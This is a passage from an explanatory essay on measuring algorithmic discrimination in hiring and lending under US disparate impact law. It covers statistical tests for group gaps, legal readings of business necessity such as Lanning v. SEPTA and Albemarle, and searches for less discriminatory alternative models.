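$$\widehat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}\left(SR_k - \overline{SR}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{SR_k(1-SR_k)}{n_k} ,$$

where $\overline{SR}$ is the average of the groups' rates. In the example with 20 groups, the two terms almost cancel, as they should.

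Finding a confidence interval for this estimate requires another correction. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original data. Each draw adds a second round of sampling noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract that noise too. They tested this on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. Without any correction, intervals meant to contain the true variance 95 per cent of the time did so at most 15 per cent of the time. With one correction they did so at most 68 per cent of the time, and with both, between 93 and 99.7 per cent.

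Another comparison used a model fitted to census income data and grouped people by race and age. The uncorrected intervals indicated real differences in how often the model correctly identified high earners, but the corrected intervals included zero.

The correction assumes that each group's sampling error can be estimated from its own data. If a model rejects all five members of a group, the formula estimates that group's sampling error as zero and subtracts nothing, as it does for every group of one. A single variance does not identify which group is worse off. If a model selects 30 per cent of people in each of 39 groups and 10 per cent in the fortieth, the true standard deviation between groups is only about 3 points. A developer could easily accept that figure and overlook the fortieth group, so the method is better suited to choosing between models than to assessing a complaint from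 one group.

### Unfairness as a rejected null hypothesis

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) builds uncertainty into the definition of fairness. Under its definition, a model violates statistical parity for a group if a test rejects the null hypothesis that the group's selection rate equals everyone else's. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), also bases auditing on this test.

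The procedure counts the people selected and rejected in the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation that initially treats every possible selection rate as equally likely, then checks whether a 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two rates includes zero. Unlike partial pooling, this calculation does not use data from other groups to estimate the group's rate.

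The definition prevents some false alarms. Ferrara and colleagues fitted models to criminal justice records, using 20 random divisions of the data into training and test sets. For one small combined group, a fixed limit of 10 percentage points indicated a violation in roughly half the divisions, while their test gave the same result in all 20.

The test will rarely find a violation against a small group, however badly the model treats it. Ferrara and colleagues map this "no-power" zone themselves. If a model rejects 90 per cent of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the test can find that it is at a disadvantage, because $0.9^{35}$ is about 0.025, the threshold in each direction for a two-tailed test at the 5 per cent level. By the same arithmetic, an employer that rejects 98 per cent of applicants could reject every member of a group of about 180 without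 the test finding a violation.

The definition therefore makes a model's fairness depend on how many people the auditor examined. The unfair model with rates of 30 and 18 per cent would usually count as fair with 20 people in each group and almost always as unfair with 590. As with the courts' significance test, an employer could turn a violation into compliance by keeping less data. Himmelreich and colleagues call this presumption of fairness the "optimist's model" and the presumption of unfairness used for a certificate the "pessimist's model".

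Ferrara and colleagues have a partial answer. Their procedure reports an interval as well as a verdict, they present the map of the no-power zone as a guide to how much data an audit needs, and they describe a negative result as a failure to find a significant violation. Reporting results this way makes clear what the test can detect. But if the test is used to define a violation, failing to find a significant one is treated as proof that there is none.

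An auditor could use the interval around the estimated gap to reach one of three verdicts instead of two: violation if the whole interval lies outside the tolerated range, compliance if it all lies inside, and insufficient data otherwise. Most small groups would fall into the third category. The employer would then at least know to look for other evidence, and a lack of applicants would not count in the model's favour.

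The Bayesian calculation finds no violation in the Providence exam because the 95 per cent interval includes zero. But it also gives a probability of about 85 per cent that the true admission rate was lower for Black applicants than for white applicants. That probability is well above the civil standard of more likely than not, although it depends on the starting assumption and counts even gaps too small to matter.

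An auditor can also collect evidence that does not depend on how many members of a group apply. Morla and colleagues used matched profiles that differ only in the name, and an auditor can create as many of these as the test requires, including profiles for Black women. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four language models across hiring, lending and medical triage. The effects in hiring were small, and profiles with names that suggested white men received the lowest scores. But this method detects only a response to the name itself. If a model penalises employment gaps, it will penalise both matched profiles equally, and the auditor will find no difference even if the penalty excludes far more women than men.

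## Business necessity as a constraint

A penalty for employment gaps may exclude far more women than men and still be lawful if the delivery company can prove that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress did not define that phrase, and the only legislative history it allowed courts to consult was a short memorandum referring to *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Supporters of strict and lenient tests both claimed victory. Judges and officials have since read the phrase in at least three ways, each of which would set a different condition for developers.

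### The minimum the job requires

The strictest reading of business necessity comes from the Third Circuit's *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), a dispute over a running test. In 1991 the authority (SEPTA), which operates Philadelphia's public transport, began requiring applicants for its transit police to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In 1993 and 1996, 55.6 per cent of men and 6.7 per cent of women passed, a ratio of 0.12. SEPTA conceded the disparate impact, so the case is entirely about business necessity.

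Paul Davis, the exercise physiologist who designed the test, asked 20 experienced officers what the job demanded. They thought it reasonable to expect an officer to cover a mile in full gear in 11.78 minutes, but Davis rejected that standard because he thought anyone could meet it. He first chose an aerobic capacity of 50 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. Because of the effect on women, he lowered it to 42.5, the capacity needed to finish the run in 12 minutes. After the lawsuit began, SEPTA's statisticians found that officers with higher aerobic capacity made significantly more arrests and earned more commendations, and the trial judge accepted this as proof of business necessity.

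In *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (SEPTA), the Third Circuit reversed. It held that a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully, and that SEPTA's studies showed only that "more is better". One of SEPTA's own experts had testified that the relationship was linear, which meant that it could justify any cutoff, including one that excluded virtually every woman. Judge Weis dissented, arguing that employers bear a lighter burden when public safety is at stake.

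SEPTA eventually won. According to the later opinion on Justia, the trial judge found that any lower standard would produce officers who were a danger to themselves and the public. In *Lanning v. S.E. Pennsylvania Transp. Auth* (2002), the Third Circuit accepted that SEPTA had proved its standard was the minimum necessary.

To write this reading as an inequality, let $p(s)$ be the share of people with score $s$ who would do the job successfully, and let $c$ be the cutoff. The employer would have to show that

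$$p(s) < \tau \quad \text{for every } s < c ,$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest chance of success that the employer has to accept. Suppose the delivery company gives applicants a dispatching exercise, and that 60 per cent of people who score 50 would succeed, 70 per cent of those who score 60, 80 per cent at 70 and 90 per cent at 80. A cutoff of 80 meets the condition only if the company may insist on a 90 per cent chance of success. If 70 per cent is good enough, the cutoff has to come down to 60. The chance of success rises steadily, with no jump to mark a minimum, so the data cannot supply $\tau$.

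### A demonstrated relation to performance

The Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) sets a looser standard. Employers may use a test with a discriminatory effect if professionally acceptable methods show that it predicts, or correlates significantly with, important elements of the work. The Third Circuit read *Albemarle* as support for its own standard, because the justices also doubted that the cutoff reflected what new workers needed. But the central requirement is a relation between scores and performance, which can be written as $\rho(s, Y) > 0$, where $s$ is the score, $Y$ is a measure of performance, and $\rho$ is the correlation.

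Albemarle ran a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, and had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. Applicants for those jobs had to pass two general ability tests. Four months before trial, the company hired a psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for plant officials to carry out. The officials compared the test scores of 105 employees in ten job groups with rankings by two supervisors. Scores on one test correlated significantly with the rankings in three groups. The other test came in two supposedly interchangeable forms, and at least one form had a significant correlation in seven groups. For the pair of tests that applicants had to pass, the correlation was significant in two groups.

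The Supreme Court rejected the study more for its design than for its patchy correlations. The company had asked supervisors only which employees "did a better job", so nobody could know what criteria they had used. Nobody had analysed the skills each job required. Most of the employees studied held senior jobs, although the tests screened people for entry-level ones, and all but four of the 105 were white. A developer who fits a model to supervisors' ratings of current employees relies on the same kind of data and is open to the same objections.

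### A rational purpose

The 2026 opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel sets the least demanding standard for employers, under which a practice need only rationally serve a valid business purpose. Under the opinion, aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are presumptively job related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can lead to liability. This standard does not provide a mathematical inequality that could constrain a model. Almost any model fitted to a workplace outcome would satisfy it, and so might a model with no predictive value if the employer had a plausible reason to expect it to be predictive.

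The opinion's best practical argument is the burden of validation. By its count, one kind of validation study requires 34 "essential" items of documentation, and the other two require 19 and 25. The rational-purpose test is harder to reconcile with *Griggs*, because Duke Power lost even though it believed that its tests would improve its workforce in general, which is a rational purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the company's history created a serious risk of intentional discrimination, although the lower courts in that case had found no such intent. The opinion is advice to the EEOC and does not bind judges in private suits.

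### Three kinds of validation

The most detailed standards between a strict minimum and a rational purpose are in the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which allow three ways to validate a test.

- **Criterion-related validation** uses data to show that scores predict or correlate with important elements of performance. The delivery company could compare applicants' scores with the mistakes they later make as dispatchers.
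- **Content validation** shows that the test is a representative sample of the work, such as an hour spent dispatching simulated calls.
- **Construct validation** shows that the test measures a trait, such as attention under pressure, and that the trait matters for the job.

A learned model will usually need criterion-related validation. Content validation depends on how closely the test resembles the work, which a person has to judge. Employers cannot rely mainly on content validation for tests of traits such as intelligence, personality or judgment, which would rule it out for games like the ones pymetrics uses to reveal a willingness to take risks. Construct validation generally requires criterion-related studies too. An employer that buys a model stays responsible for its validity, and under the EEOC's rules it cannot offer the vendor's reputation or promotional literature as evidence.

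### Significant but nearly useless

For criterion-related validation, the Guidelines already contain a condition that a program could check. The agencies generally accept that a test is related to performance if the correlation is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. For a positive correlation $r$ in a study of $n$ people, this means roughly

$$r \ge \frac{1.96}{\sqrt n} .$$

The required correlation shrinks as the study grows. Suppose half of all dispatchers are rated satisfactory, and the company compares the higher-scoring half with the lower-scoring half. The correlation is then the share rated satisfactory in the higher-scoring half minus the share in the lower-scoring half.

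| People in the study | Smallest significant correlation | Satisfactory, high scorers | Satisfactory, low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 60% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 51% | 49% |

With 10,000 people, a test can meet the condition even if hiring high scorers would yield only one more satisfactory dispatcher per hundred than hiring at random. But for a small employer with 50 dispatchers, a test whose true correlation is 0.2 will reach significance less than a third of the time.

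In the Guidelines, the EEOC and the other agencies promised "close review" of any test that has a large adverse impact and only a low correlation in a large study. They set no single minimum correlation for all jobs and asked employers to consider the size of the impact and the available alternatives. An investigator can weigh these factors together, but an algorithm would need a rule for how much correlation justifies a given impact, and the Guidelines do not give one.

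The Guidelines also warn employers against reporting validity in the same sample used to calculate the best weights, an easy mistake with a learned model. If an ordinary linear model fits 40 features of pure noise to the ratings of 100 dispatchers, its scores will typically correlate at about 0.6 with those ratings but won't correlate with the ratings of other dispatchers. The remedy is to test the model on people whose data wasn't used to fit it, which the Guidelines call cross-validation.

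### Accuracy floors

In machine learning, Zafar and colleagues set out to build business necessity into the fitting of a model, and knew of no earlier work that had done so. They reversed their original method. Instead of maximising accuracy within a limit on the group gap, the algorithm minimises the gap within a limit on lost accuracy:

$$\min_\theta \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i-\bar z)\,d_\theta(x_i)\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) \le (1+\gamma)\,L(\theta^*) .$$

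The developer minimises the covariance between sex and distance from the cutoff, subject to $L(\theta) \le (1+\gamma)L(\theta^*)$. Here $L(\theta)$ is the model's loss, a measure of its errors on past data, and $L(\theta^*)$ is the loss of the best model without a fairness constraint. The developer chooses $\gamma$, the proportion of extra loss to allow.

The three models described earlier err on 10, 11 and 13 per cent of past cases and have gaps of 14, 6 and 1 points. If we use the error rate as the loss and these gaps in place of the covariance, the algorithm returns the model with the 14-point gap when $\gamma$ is zero. With $\gamma = 0.1$ it may err on up to 11 per cent of cases, and the gap falls to 6 points. With $\gamma = 0.3$ the gap falls to 1 point. Zafar and colleagues also describe limits on the loss for particular people, so that the new model does not reject anyone among them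 whom the ordinary model would have selected. A developer could use these limits to stop the algorithm from closing a gap merely by rejecting more men.

As a version of business necessity, the floor has a serious defect, because it compares a model only with the best model the algorithm could find. Suppose the features say so little about dispatching that even the best model errs on 45 per cent of cases, when tossing a coin would err on 50. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the algorithm may return a model that errs on 49.5 per cent. That model is nearly as accurate as the best one and nearly worthless, and an employer could hardly justify a disparate impact with it. (Minimising the gap comes closer to the third step of the legal inquiry, the search for a less discriminatory alternative.)

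A developer can avoid this by setting an absolute floor, such as a correlation of at least $\rho_0$ with performance, and by requiring confidence that the model meets it. The held-out test that Thomas and colleagues use for selection rates would work here too, with $g = \rho_0 - \rho$. In large samples, an approximate 95 per cent lower bound on the true correlation is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) - \frac{1.645}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right) .$$

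If the floor is 0.2, a model with an observed correlation of 0.30 needs about 240 people in the held-out data to pass. The weak predictor with a correlation of 0.02 fails even with 10,000 people, because its lower bound is about 0.004. So a larger study no longer makes a bad test look acceptable. But the developer had to choose 0.2, and neither the statute nor the Guidelines specifies that number.

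### Equal treatment of the equally qualified

Another approach puts the justification inside the measure of impact. Conditional parity requires equal selection rates among people with the same legitimate qualifications. If $Q$ stands for those qualifications, the condition is

$$\Pr(\text{selected} \mid \text{man}, Q=q) = \Pr(\text{selected} \mid \text{woman}, Q=q) \quad \text{for every } q .$$

The earlier model that passed 70 per cent of people with dispatching experience and 30 per cent of people without it satisfies this condition everywhere. That includes the company's city, where fewer women had experience and the impact ratio was 0.70. If dispatchers need experience, this result seems right, since the model treats equally experienced men and women alike.

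However, whether a rule meets the condition depends on what the developer includes in $Q$. Suppose the company rejects everyone who has spent more than a year out of work and selects everyone else. If the developer counts continuous employment as a legitimate qualification, the rule meets the condition perfectly, even if far more women than men have gaps that long, because it rejects everyone with such a gap and selects everyone without one, regardless of sex. The business necessity test is supposed to determine whether the employer may use gaps in this way, but to apply conditional parity, the developer must already have assumed an answer in choosing $Q$.

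### A model that predicts biased reviews

All these conditions rely on a record of past performance, which can be wrong. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women have worked as dispatchers and that 600 of each are good at the job. Supervisors correctly rate the other 400 of each unsatisfactory. They rate all 600 good men satisfactory, but only 400 of the good women. The 200 good women they rate unsatisfactory had taken career breaks before they joined, and none of the men had.

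One model predicts these ratings perfectly by combining a measure of skill with a penalty for career breaks. Another omits the penalty and selects exactly the people who are good at the job.

| Measure | Model that predicts the ratings | Model that selects good dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the ratings | 100% | 90% |
| Correlation with the ratings | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Selected, among men and women rated satisfactory | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
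| Selected, among men and women rated unsatisfactory | 0% and 0% | 0% and 33% |
| Rated satisfactory, among men and women selected | 100% and 100% | 100% and 67% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 1.00 |

An accuracy floor of 95 per cent rules out the model that selects good dispatchers. A floor like that of Zafar and colleagues is stricter still if the loss is the error rate, because the best model makes no errors and a percentage increase over zero allows none. The biased model satisfies conditional parity, with the rating as the qualification, while the other model violates it by selecting a third of the women with unsatisfactory ratings. A confidence bound makes matters worse, because more data would increase certainty that the biased model is valid.

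Raghavan and Kim call this problem label bias. Only the impact ratio, which does not depend on the ratings, counts against the biased model.

But the ratio does not prove that the ratings are biased. Fair supervisors would have given the same ratings if only 400 of the women had been good at the job. The model that predicts the ratings would then be right, and the other model would select 200 poor dispatchers. No calculation from the features, the ratings and sex can distinguish these two situations. Zafar and colleagues assume that biased records still contain some information about the truth, which makes fitting a model worthwhile but does not reveal how much of the gap comes from bias. They also suggest that disparate impact may be a misleading measure of fairness where unbiased outcomes are available. A developer would therefore have to determine whether the ratings are biased before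 choosing the constraint.

Raghavan and Kim recommend looking for label bias by fitting a separate model for each group. If the best model for women differs sharply from the best model for men, similar men and women may be receiving different ratings. The check works less well when a measure of performance is wrong for everyone. If supervisors marked down both men and women who had taken career breaks, the two models would be similar, but the penalty would still be unjustified and fall mostly on women.

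The company needs evidence from outside the data set. It could have reviewers score recorded calls without knowing who took them, or analyse which parts of the job matter and rate employees on each one separately. Under the EEOC's Guidelines, employers should examine every measure of performance for bias, and take particular care when groups' results differ significantly, as they do here. The Guidelines also let employers use some measures, including error rates, absenteeism and length of service, without a full job analysis if they can show that these matter to the job. Such measures are less subjective than a supervisor's opinion, but they can also mislead. If women leave because a supervisor treats them badly, a model that predicts length of service will learn to reject women.

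### The people nobody hired

An employer sees how people perform only if it hires them. Suppose the delivery company hired 200 of 1,000 applicants and 160 of those hired did well. The company can tell from its records only that between 16 and 96 per cent of the applicants were suitable, because the 800 it rejected might all have failed or all have succeeded.

Missing outcomes also distort the correlation. If the company hires mostly high scorers, its employees' scores vary less than its applicants' did, which weakens the measured correlation between scores and performance. If employees' scores are half as spread out, a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants falls to about 0.28 among employees. Statisticians can correct for this, but the usual correction assumes that the relation is the same below the cutoff, where the company has no data.

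This gap in the evidence matters most under the minimum-qualifications standard, because that standard concerns people below the cutoff. SEPTA had evidence about such people largely by accident. In 1991, a clerical error led it to hire a woman who had failed the run. It later commended her work and chose her as one of its two defensive tactics instructors, and she received repeated nominations for awards such as Officer of the Year. Many serving officers also failed the fitness test, and SEPTA gave some of them promotions and satisfactory evaluations. At Albemarle's mill, white employees in senior jobs could not pass the tests. Software that enforces a cutoff without exceptions will prevent errors like SEPTA's, so employers will lose this evidence that a cutoff is too high.

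An employer could collect this evidence by hiring a random sample of applicants below the cutoff. The Guidelines do not require employers to hire people for a study, and few would volunteer to hire applicants they expect to fail. Sampling is easier early in the hiring process, when the company can interview a few extra people, but an interview provides less evidence of job performance than a year of work does.

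### Validity for each group

A model can be valid overall but much less valid for a small group. If nine in ten past dispatchers were men, and the model errs on 10 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, its overall error rate is 12 per cent. A minimum requirement for overall accuracy would therefore do little to detect the difference.

Equal selection rates can also conceal a model's lower accuracy for one group. Suppose half of all men and half of all women would make good dispatchers, and the model selects half of each group but rejects 10 per cent of the good men and 30 per cent of the good women. Then 90 per cent of the men it selects are good, but only 70 per cent of the women. The impact ratio is 1, yet a good woman is three times as likely as a good man to be rejected, and managers will see the women they hired doing worse than the men.

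Raghavan and Kim propose that developers report three things before release, alongside selection rates. The first is predictive validity, including how many of the selected people succeed and how many of the people who would succeed are selected, at the cutoff employers will use. The second is the same figures for each group. The third is calibration, or whether people with the same score succeed at the same rate whatever their group. If 60 per cent of men who score 0.6 succeed but 75 per cent of women with that score do, the score underrates women.

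The calibration check has a precedent in the EEOC's Guidelines. They describe a test as potentially unfair when one group characteristically scores lower and the difference does not appear in job performance. An employer that finds this may replace the test or adjust its use, so that a person's chance of selection matches their chance of doing the job well. The agencies expected mainly large employers and test developers to study test fairness, because such studies require many employees from each group.

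That is still a severe limit. If the true correlation between a model's scores and job performance is 0.3 among women, the developer needs data on about 545 women to have an 80 per cent chance of certifying that the correlation is at least 0.2. The sample can include only women whose performance has been recorded, which excludes applicants who have not been hired.

Raghavan and Kim argue for checking a model before release because developers then have outcomes for everyone in their data, whereas after release nobody can observe outcomes for the people the model rejects. This advantage is smaller when the data cover only past employees, whom an earlier and perhaps biased process selected. Raghavan and Kim acknowledge that the results of these checks, like selection rates, still depend on the data and cutoff the developer chooses. They therefore want developers to document how they defined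 success, and they oppose any legal immunity for a model that passes, because immunity would reward developers for finding favourable data.

Reporting validity and selection rates together helps with the biased reviews. The model that predicts the ratings would have excellent validity and calibration but an impact ratio of 0.67, and an auditor who saw all three measures would have reason to ask how supervisors arrived at the ratings. An algorithm that had to satisfy conditions on all three would probably return no model.

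### Choosing the outcome

According to Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, the statutory test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. A developer can encode a narrower test of whether a model predicts a stated outcome $Y$. With recorded outcomes for enough people, the developer can also certify how well the model predicts $Y$ for similar people. But the formulas all take $Y$ as given, so they cannot test whether it was the right outcome to predict.

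At SEPTA, the case for the run depended heavily on how a good officer was defined. If a good officer is one who makes many arrests, the statisticians had shown that fitness was related to the job. If a good officer is one whom SEPTA itself rated satisfactory, the run looks much less necessary, since officers who failed it met that standard. The trial judge had to decide what transit police are for, and finally upheld the run because of the danger that less fit officers would pose to colleagues and passengers.

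## Less discriminatory alternatives as a search over models

An employer that proves business necessity can still lose at the third step, where the plaintiffs may propose what Title VII calls an "alternative employment practice". When the challenged practice is a learned model, the alternative can be another model that is fitted to the same data and about as accurate.

### What counts as an alternative

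The third step began as a remark in *Albemarle*. The Supreme Court wrote that even if an employer showed its tests were job related, the plaintiffs could point to other tests that would serve the employer's interests "without a similarly undesirable racial effect". The Court did not need to apply this to Albemarle's tests, which failed at the second step. Congress wrote the step into Title VII in 1991 without defining what counts as an alternative. It told courts to follow the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the *Wards Cove* decision.

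*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law on less discriminatory alternatives was unclear. The Supreme Court had decided only a handful of disparate impact cases, and none settled how good an alternative had to be. In *Watson*, Justice O'Connor suggested that an alternative should be equally effective and that its cost was relevant, but a majority did not join her. A majority adopted her view in *Wards Cove*, but Congress then overrode it.

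Since 1991, some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC suggested in 2023 that "comparably effective" might be enough. The Uniform Guidelines use "substantially equally valid". Courts also differ on cost. The Fourth Circuit held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971) that saving some administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice, but other courts have rejected alternatives that were expensive to adopt, especially when it was unclear that they would reduce the disparity. Black and colleagues conclude that an alternative need not perform identically and may cost something. That is a fair reading, but it leaves open how much worse or more expensive an alternative may be.

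Plaintiffs who propose a less discriminatory alternative have to show that it would reduce the disparate impact, and they seldom succeed. Black et al. (2024) cite several cases that failed for lack of evidence. In *Johnson v. City of Memphis* (2014), for example, the plaintiffs proposed replacing a practical test with simulations, and the Sixth Circuit noted that they had no data showing that simulations were as valid and less discriminatory. To get such data, plaintiffs would usually have to design a rival test, give it to a large number of people and follow their careers. Testing a rival model is much easier once plaintiffs have obtained the employer's data, because a computer can rescore past applicants in seconds.

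### Three models for the same job

Developers make many choices with no single right answer, such as which features to include and how to handle missing values. Even when those choices are fixed, fitting a model usually involves some randomness, so running the same program twice can produce two models that disagree about particular applicants. Computer scientists use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of many models with about the same accuracy. These models make mistakes about different people.

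Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the delivery company, and half of each group would make good dispatchers. The company uses Model A and could have used either of the others.

| Model | Unsuitable people passed (men / women) | Suitable people rejected (men / women) | Accuracy | Selection rates (men / women) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 / 70 | 70 / 130 | 80.0% | 56% / 44% | 12 points |
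| B | 120 / 85 | 90 / 115 | 79.5% | 53% / 47% | 6 points |
| C | 110 / 110 | 110 / 110 | 78.0% | 50% / 50% | 0 points |

Model A is equally accurate for men and women, but most of its mistakes about men get them selected and most of its mistakes about women get them rejected. Model B halves the gap but makes ten more mistakes among 2,000 people.

Black and colleagues say that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model "almost always exists". They give the example of a criminal risk assessment tool, for which Coston and colleagues found alternative models with accuracy within 1 per cent of the original's and more than 10 per cent less racial disparity in selection rates.

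*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) calculates how far a model's selection gap could be reduced in principle at a given level of accuracy. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and that 60 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women are suitable. A perfect model would select men at a rate 10 points higher. To close that gap, the developer would have to change at least 100 correct decisions, by rejecting suitable men or passing unsuitable women, which would lower accuracy to 95 per cent. An employer whose model is less than 95 per cent accurate, as most hiring models are, therefore cannot argue that arithmetic makes its gap unavoidable. However, the calculation assumes that someone already knows who is suitable. The paper notes that a model built on real features may be unable to achieve the same combination of accuracy and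 gap, so the result is weaker support for "almost always" than it first appears.

### The tolerance decides the case

If $\Delta(h)$ is the gap between groups under model $h$ and $\text{acc}(h)$ is its accuracy, a less discriminatory alternative to the current model $h_0$ is any model $h$ for which

$$\Delta(h) \le \Delta(h_0) - \mu \quad\text{and}\quad \text{acc}(h) \ge \text{acc}(h_0) - t .$$

The margin $\mu$ is the smallest reduction in the gap that counts, and the tolerance $t$ is the largest loss of accuracy the employer has to accept. (Accuracy stands in here for the employer's business need, with all the trouble that causes when the recorded outcomes are wrong.)

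With the margin at 5 points, the outcome for the same company, applicants and models depends on the tolerance $t$. If the alternative must be equally effective, $t$ is zero, neither B nor C qualifies, and the company wins. If $t$ is half a point, B qualifies and the company loses unless it adopts B. If $t$ is two points, C also qualifies.

Accuracy losses can also accumulate beyond the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, the plaintiffs can demand B but not C, which is two points less accurate than A. But once the company has switched to B, C is only 1.5 points less accurate than the current model, so the next plaintiff can demand C. Measuring every alternative against the most accurate model would prevent this.

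Lenders have already faced this question because similar rules apply to credit. Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants and looked for alternatives by trying different subsets of the model's features and different settings. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor based its tolerance on the margin of uncertainty in Upstart's performance measure, reasoning that any model within that margin served the company's purpose as well as the original. It found several less discriminatory models within the margin. Upstart replied that the approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. The process took most of two years and ended in an impasse, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor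 could recommend a replacement.

The monitor's reasoning has the advantage of taking the tolerance from the company's own figures, but if the uncertainty comes from a limited sample, the tolerance depends on how much data the company has. For a model that is 80 per cent accurate, the 95 per cent margin is about 5.5 points with 200 test cases, 1.8 points with 2,000 and 0.55 points with 20,000. Model C would be an acceptable alternative at a small company but not at a large one, although the loss of accuracy is the same.

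Other lenders set their own performance tolerance. *The Fair Lending Model*, a 2026 interview study, draws on 35 conversations with people in the field, according to Upturn, an advocacy organisation that co-wrote it. A few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one within a performance tolerance of 1 to 2 per cent. Others did much less, and one complained of having "no concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators.

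### Searching all the linear models

Retraining a model many times and picking the best is simple, but it can miss a better one. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) searches exhaustively within the class of linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. It replaces overall accuracy with two limits, each with a small tolerance: the alternative may not reject more of the people who would repay than the current model does, or approve more of those who would default. Without separate limits, an alternative could match the current model's accuracy while making more of the mistakes that cost the lender most.

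The program gives every applicant a variable that equals 1 if the model misclassifies that person. The solver then searches combinations of weights, discarding whole families of models once it can prove that none of them beats the best found so far. It returns that best model and a lower limit on the gap any linear model could achieve. If the best model's gap equals that limit, no linear model can achieve a smaller gap on those data.

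Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three public data sets, covering two types of original model and three sets of lending conditions. With a time limit of one hour per audit, they found a less discriminatory alternative in all 18 and certified the best possible one in 14. In the clearest case, lenders rejected people who would have repaid at rates that differed by 13.9 percentage points between applicants with thin credit files and everyone else. The alternative cut this gap to 3.3 points while wrongly rejecting and wrongly approving fewer applicants. A thin file is not a protected trait, however, and the gap in that audit was in error rates. An employment plaintiff would normally start from selection rates, which the method can also handle.

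Exhaustive search becomes slow as the problem grows, and Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard. This means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The problem resembles picking numbers from a long list so that they add up to an exact total. Getting very close to the total is easy, though, and Laufer and colleagues show that getting very close to a target gap is also easy if the developer knows the whole population. So if the law only asks for a reduction of at least $\mu$, NP-hardness gives an employer little excuse for not finding a better model. The practical obstacle is that employers have only a sample of the population.

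### The best of a hundred models

Suppose a developer fits 100 models that each select about 40 per cent of people, with a true gap of 8 points between men and women, and measures each model's gap on 500 men and 500 women. Chance moves each measurement by about 3 points either way. If the measurements are independent, the smallest of the 100 will typically be close to zero, and the developer will report a model that seems to have almost eliminated the disparity. Among the next applicants, its gap will be 8 points, like all the others. Testing the models on the same people tends to make their measurement errors similar, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

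The developer can correct this by using three separate sets of people, fitting the models on the first, picking the winner on the second, and measuring the winner once on the third. In the example, the measurement on the third set will average 8 points. If the developer then used the third set to pick another model, its measurement of that model would be biased, as with any held-out data.

In their audits, Gillis and colleagues fitted each alternative to the same data on which they reported its gain. In one data set of 1,000 borrowers, the audit sample had about 200 people described by 56 features. The original model rejected 36 per cent of those who would repay, while the alternative rejected none of them and had no gap between men and women. The alternative had probably partly memorised the sample. When they checked all 18 alternatives on separate test data, the gains held up in 15.

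Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 versions of each kind of model, drew 100 at random, chose the one with the smallest gap on evaluation data, and then measured its gap on test data. They repeated the draw 2,000 times. On income data, the chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 points smaller than the average of the other models drawn, with no significant change in usefulness. The chosen random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, had a gap about 1 point smaller and was slightly more useful. The chosen logistic regression had a gap 1.7 points smaller but was less useful. On the data set of 1,000 borrowers, no reduction was statistically significant.

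They also recorded how often the chosen model turned out to be the least discriminatory of the 100. This happened between 30 and 73 per cent of the time on the income data, but only between 0.4 and 1.8 per cent of the time on the small data set. Picking at random would succeed 1 per cent of the time, so a developer with so little data can run the whole search in good faith and learn almost nothing from it.

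The problem is worse for a plaintiff, because both sides may have seen all the data by the time of a trial. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd rule that selects exactly the people who did well in the employer's old records, plus everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first group and has no gap on the second, so it appears to beat any model the employer could have used. No judge would accept this rule, but a very flexible model can do something similar less visibly. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court should ask how an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform on new people, and should be more suspicious of a complicated model than a simple one. The third step is therefore partly a matter of judgment, even when both sides agree on the margin and the tolerance.

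With fresh data, learned models make it easier for plaintiffs to meet the First Circuit's demand for "equal confidence" that their alternative has a smaller impact. If the company tried Model A on one group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women and Model B on another, the 6-point improvement would be about 1.9 standard deviations, just short of significance. If both models score the same people and disagree about one in ten of them, the improvement is about 4.3 standard deviations, because the people they agree about add no noise.

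### Testing whether an algorithm can be improved

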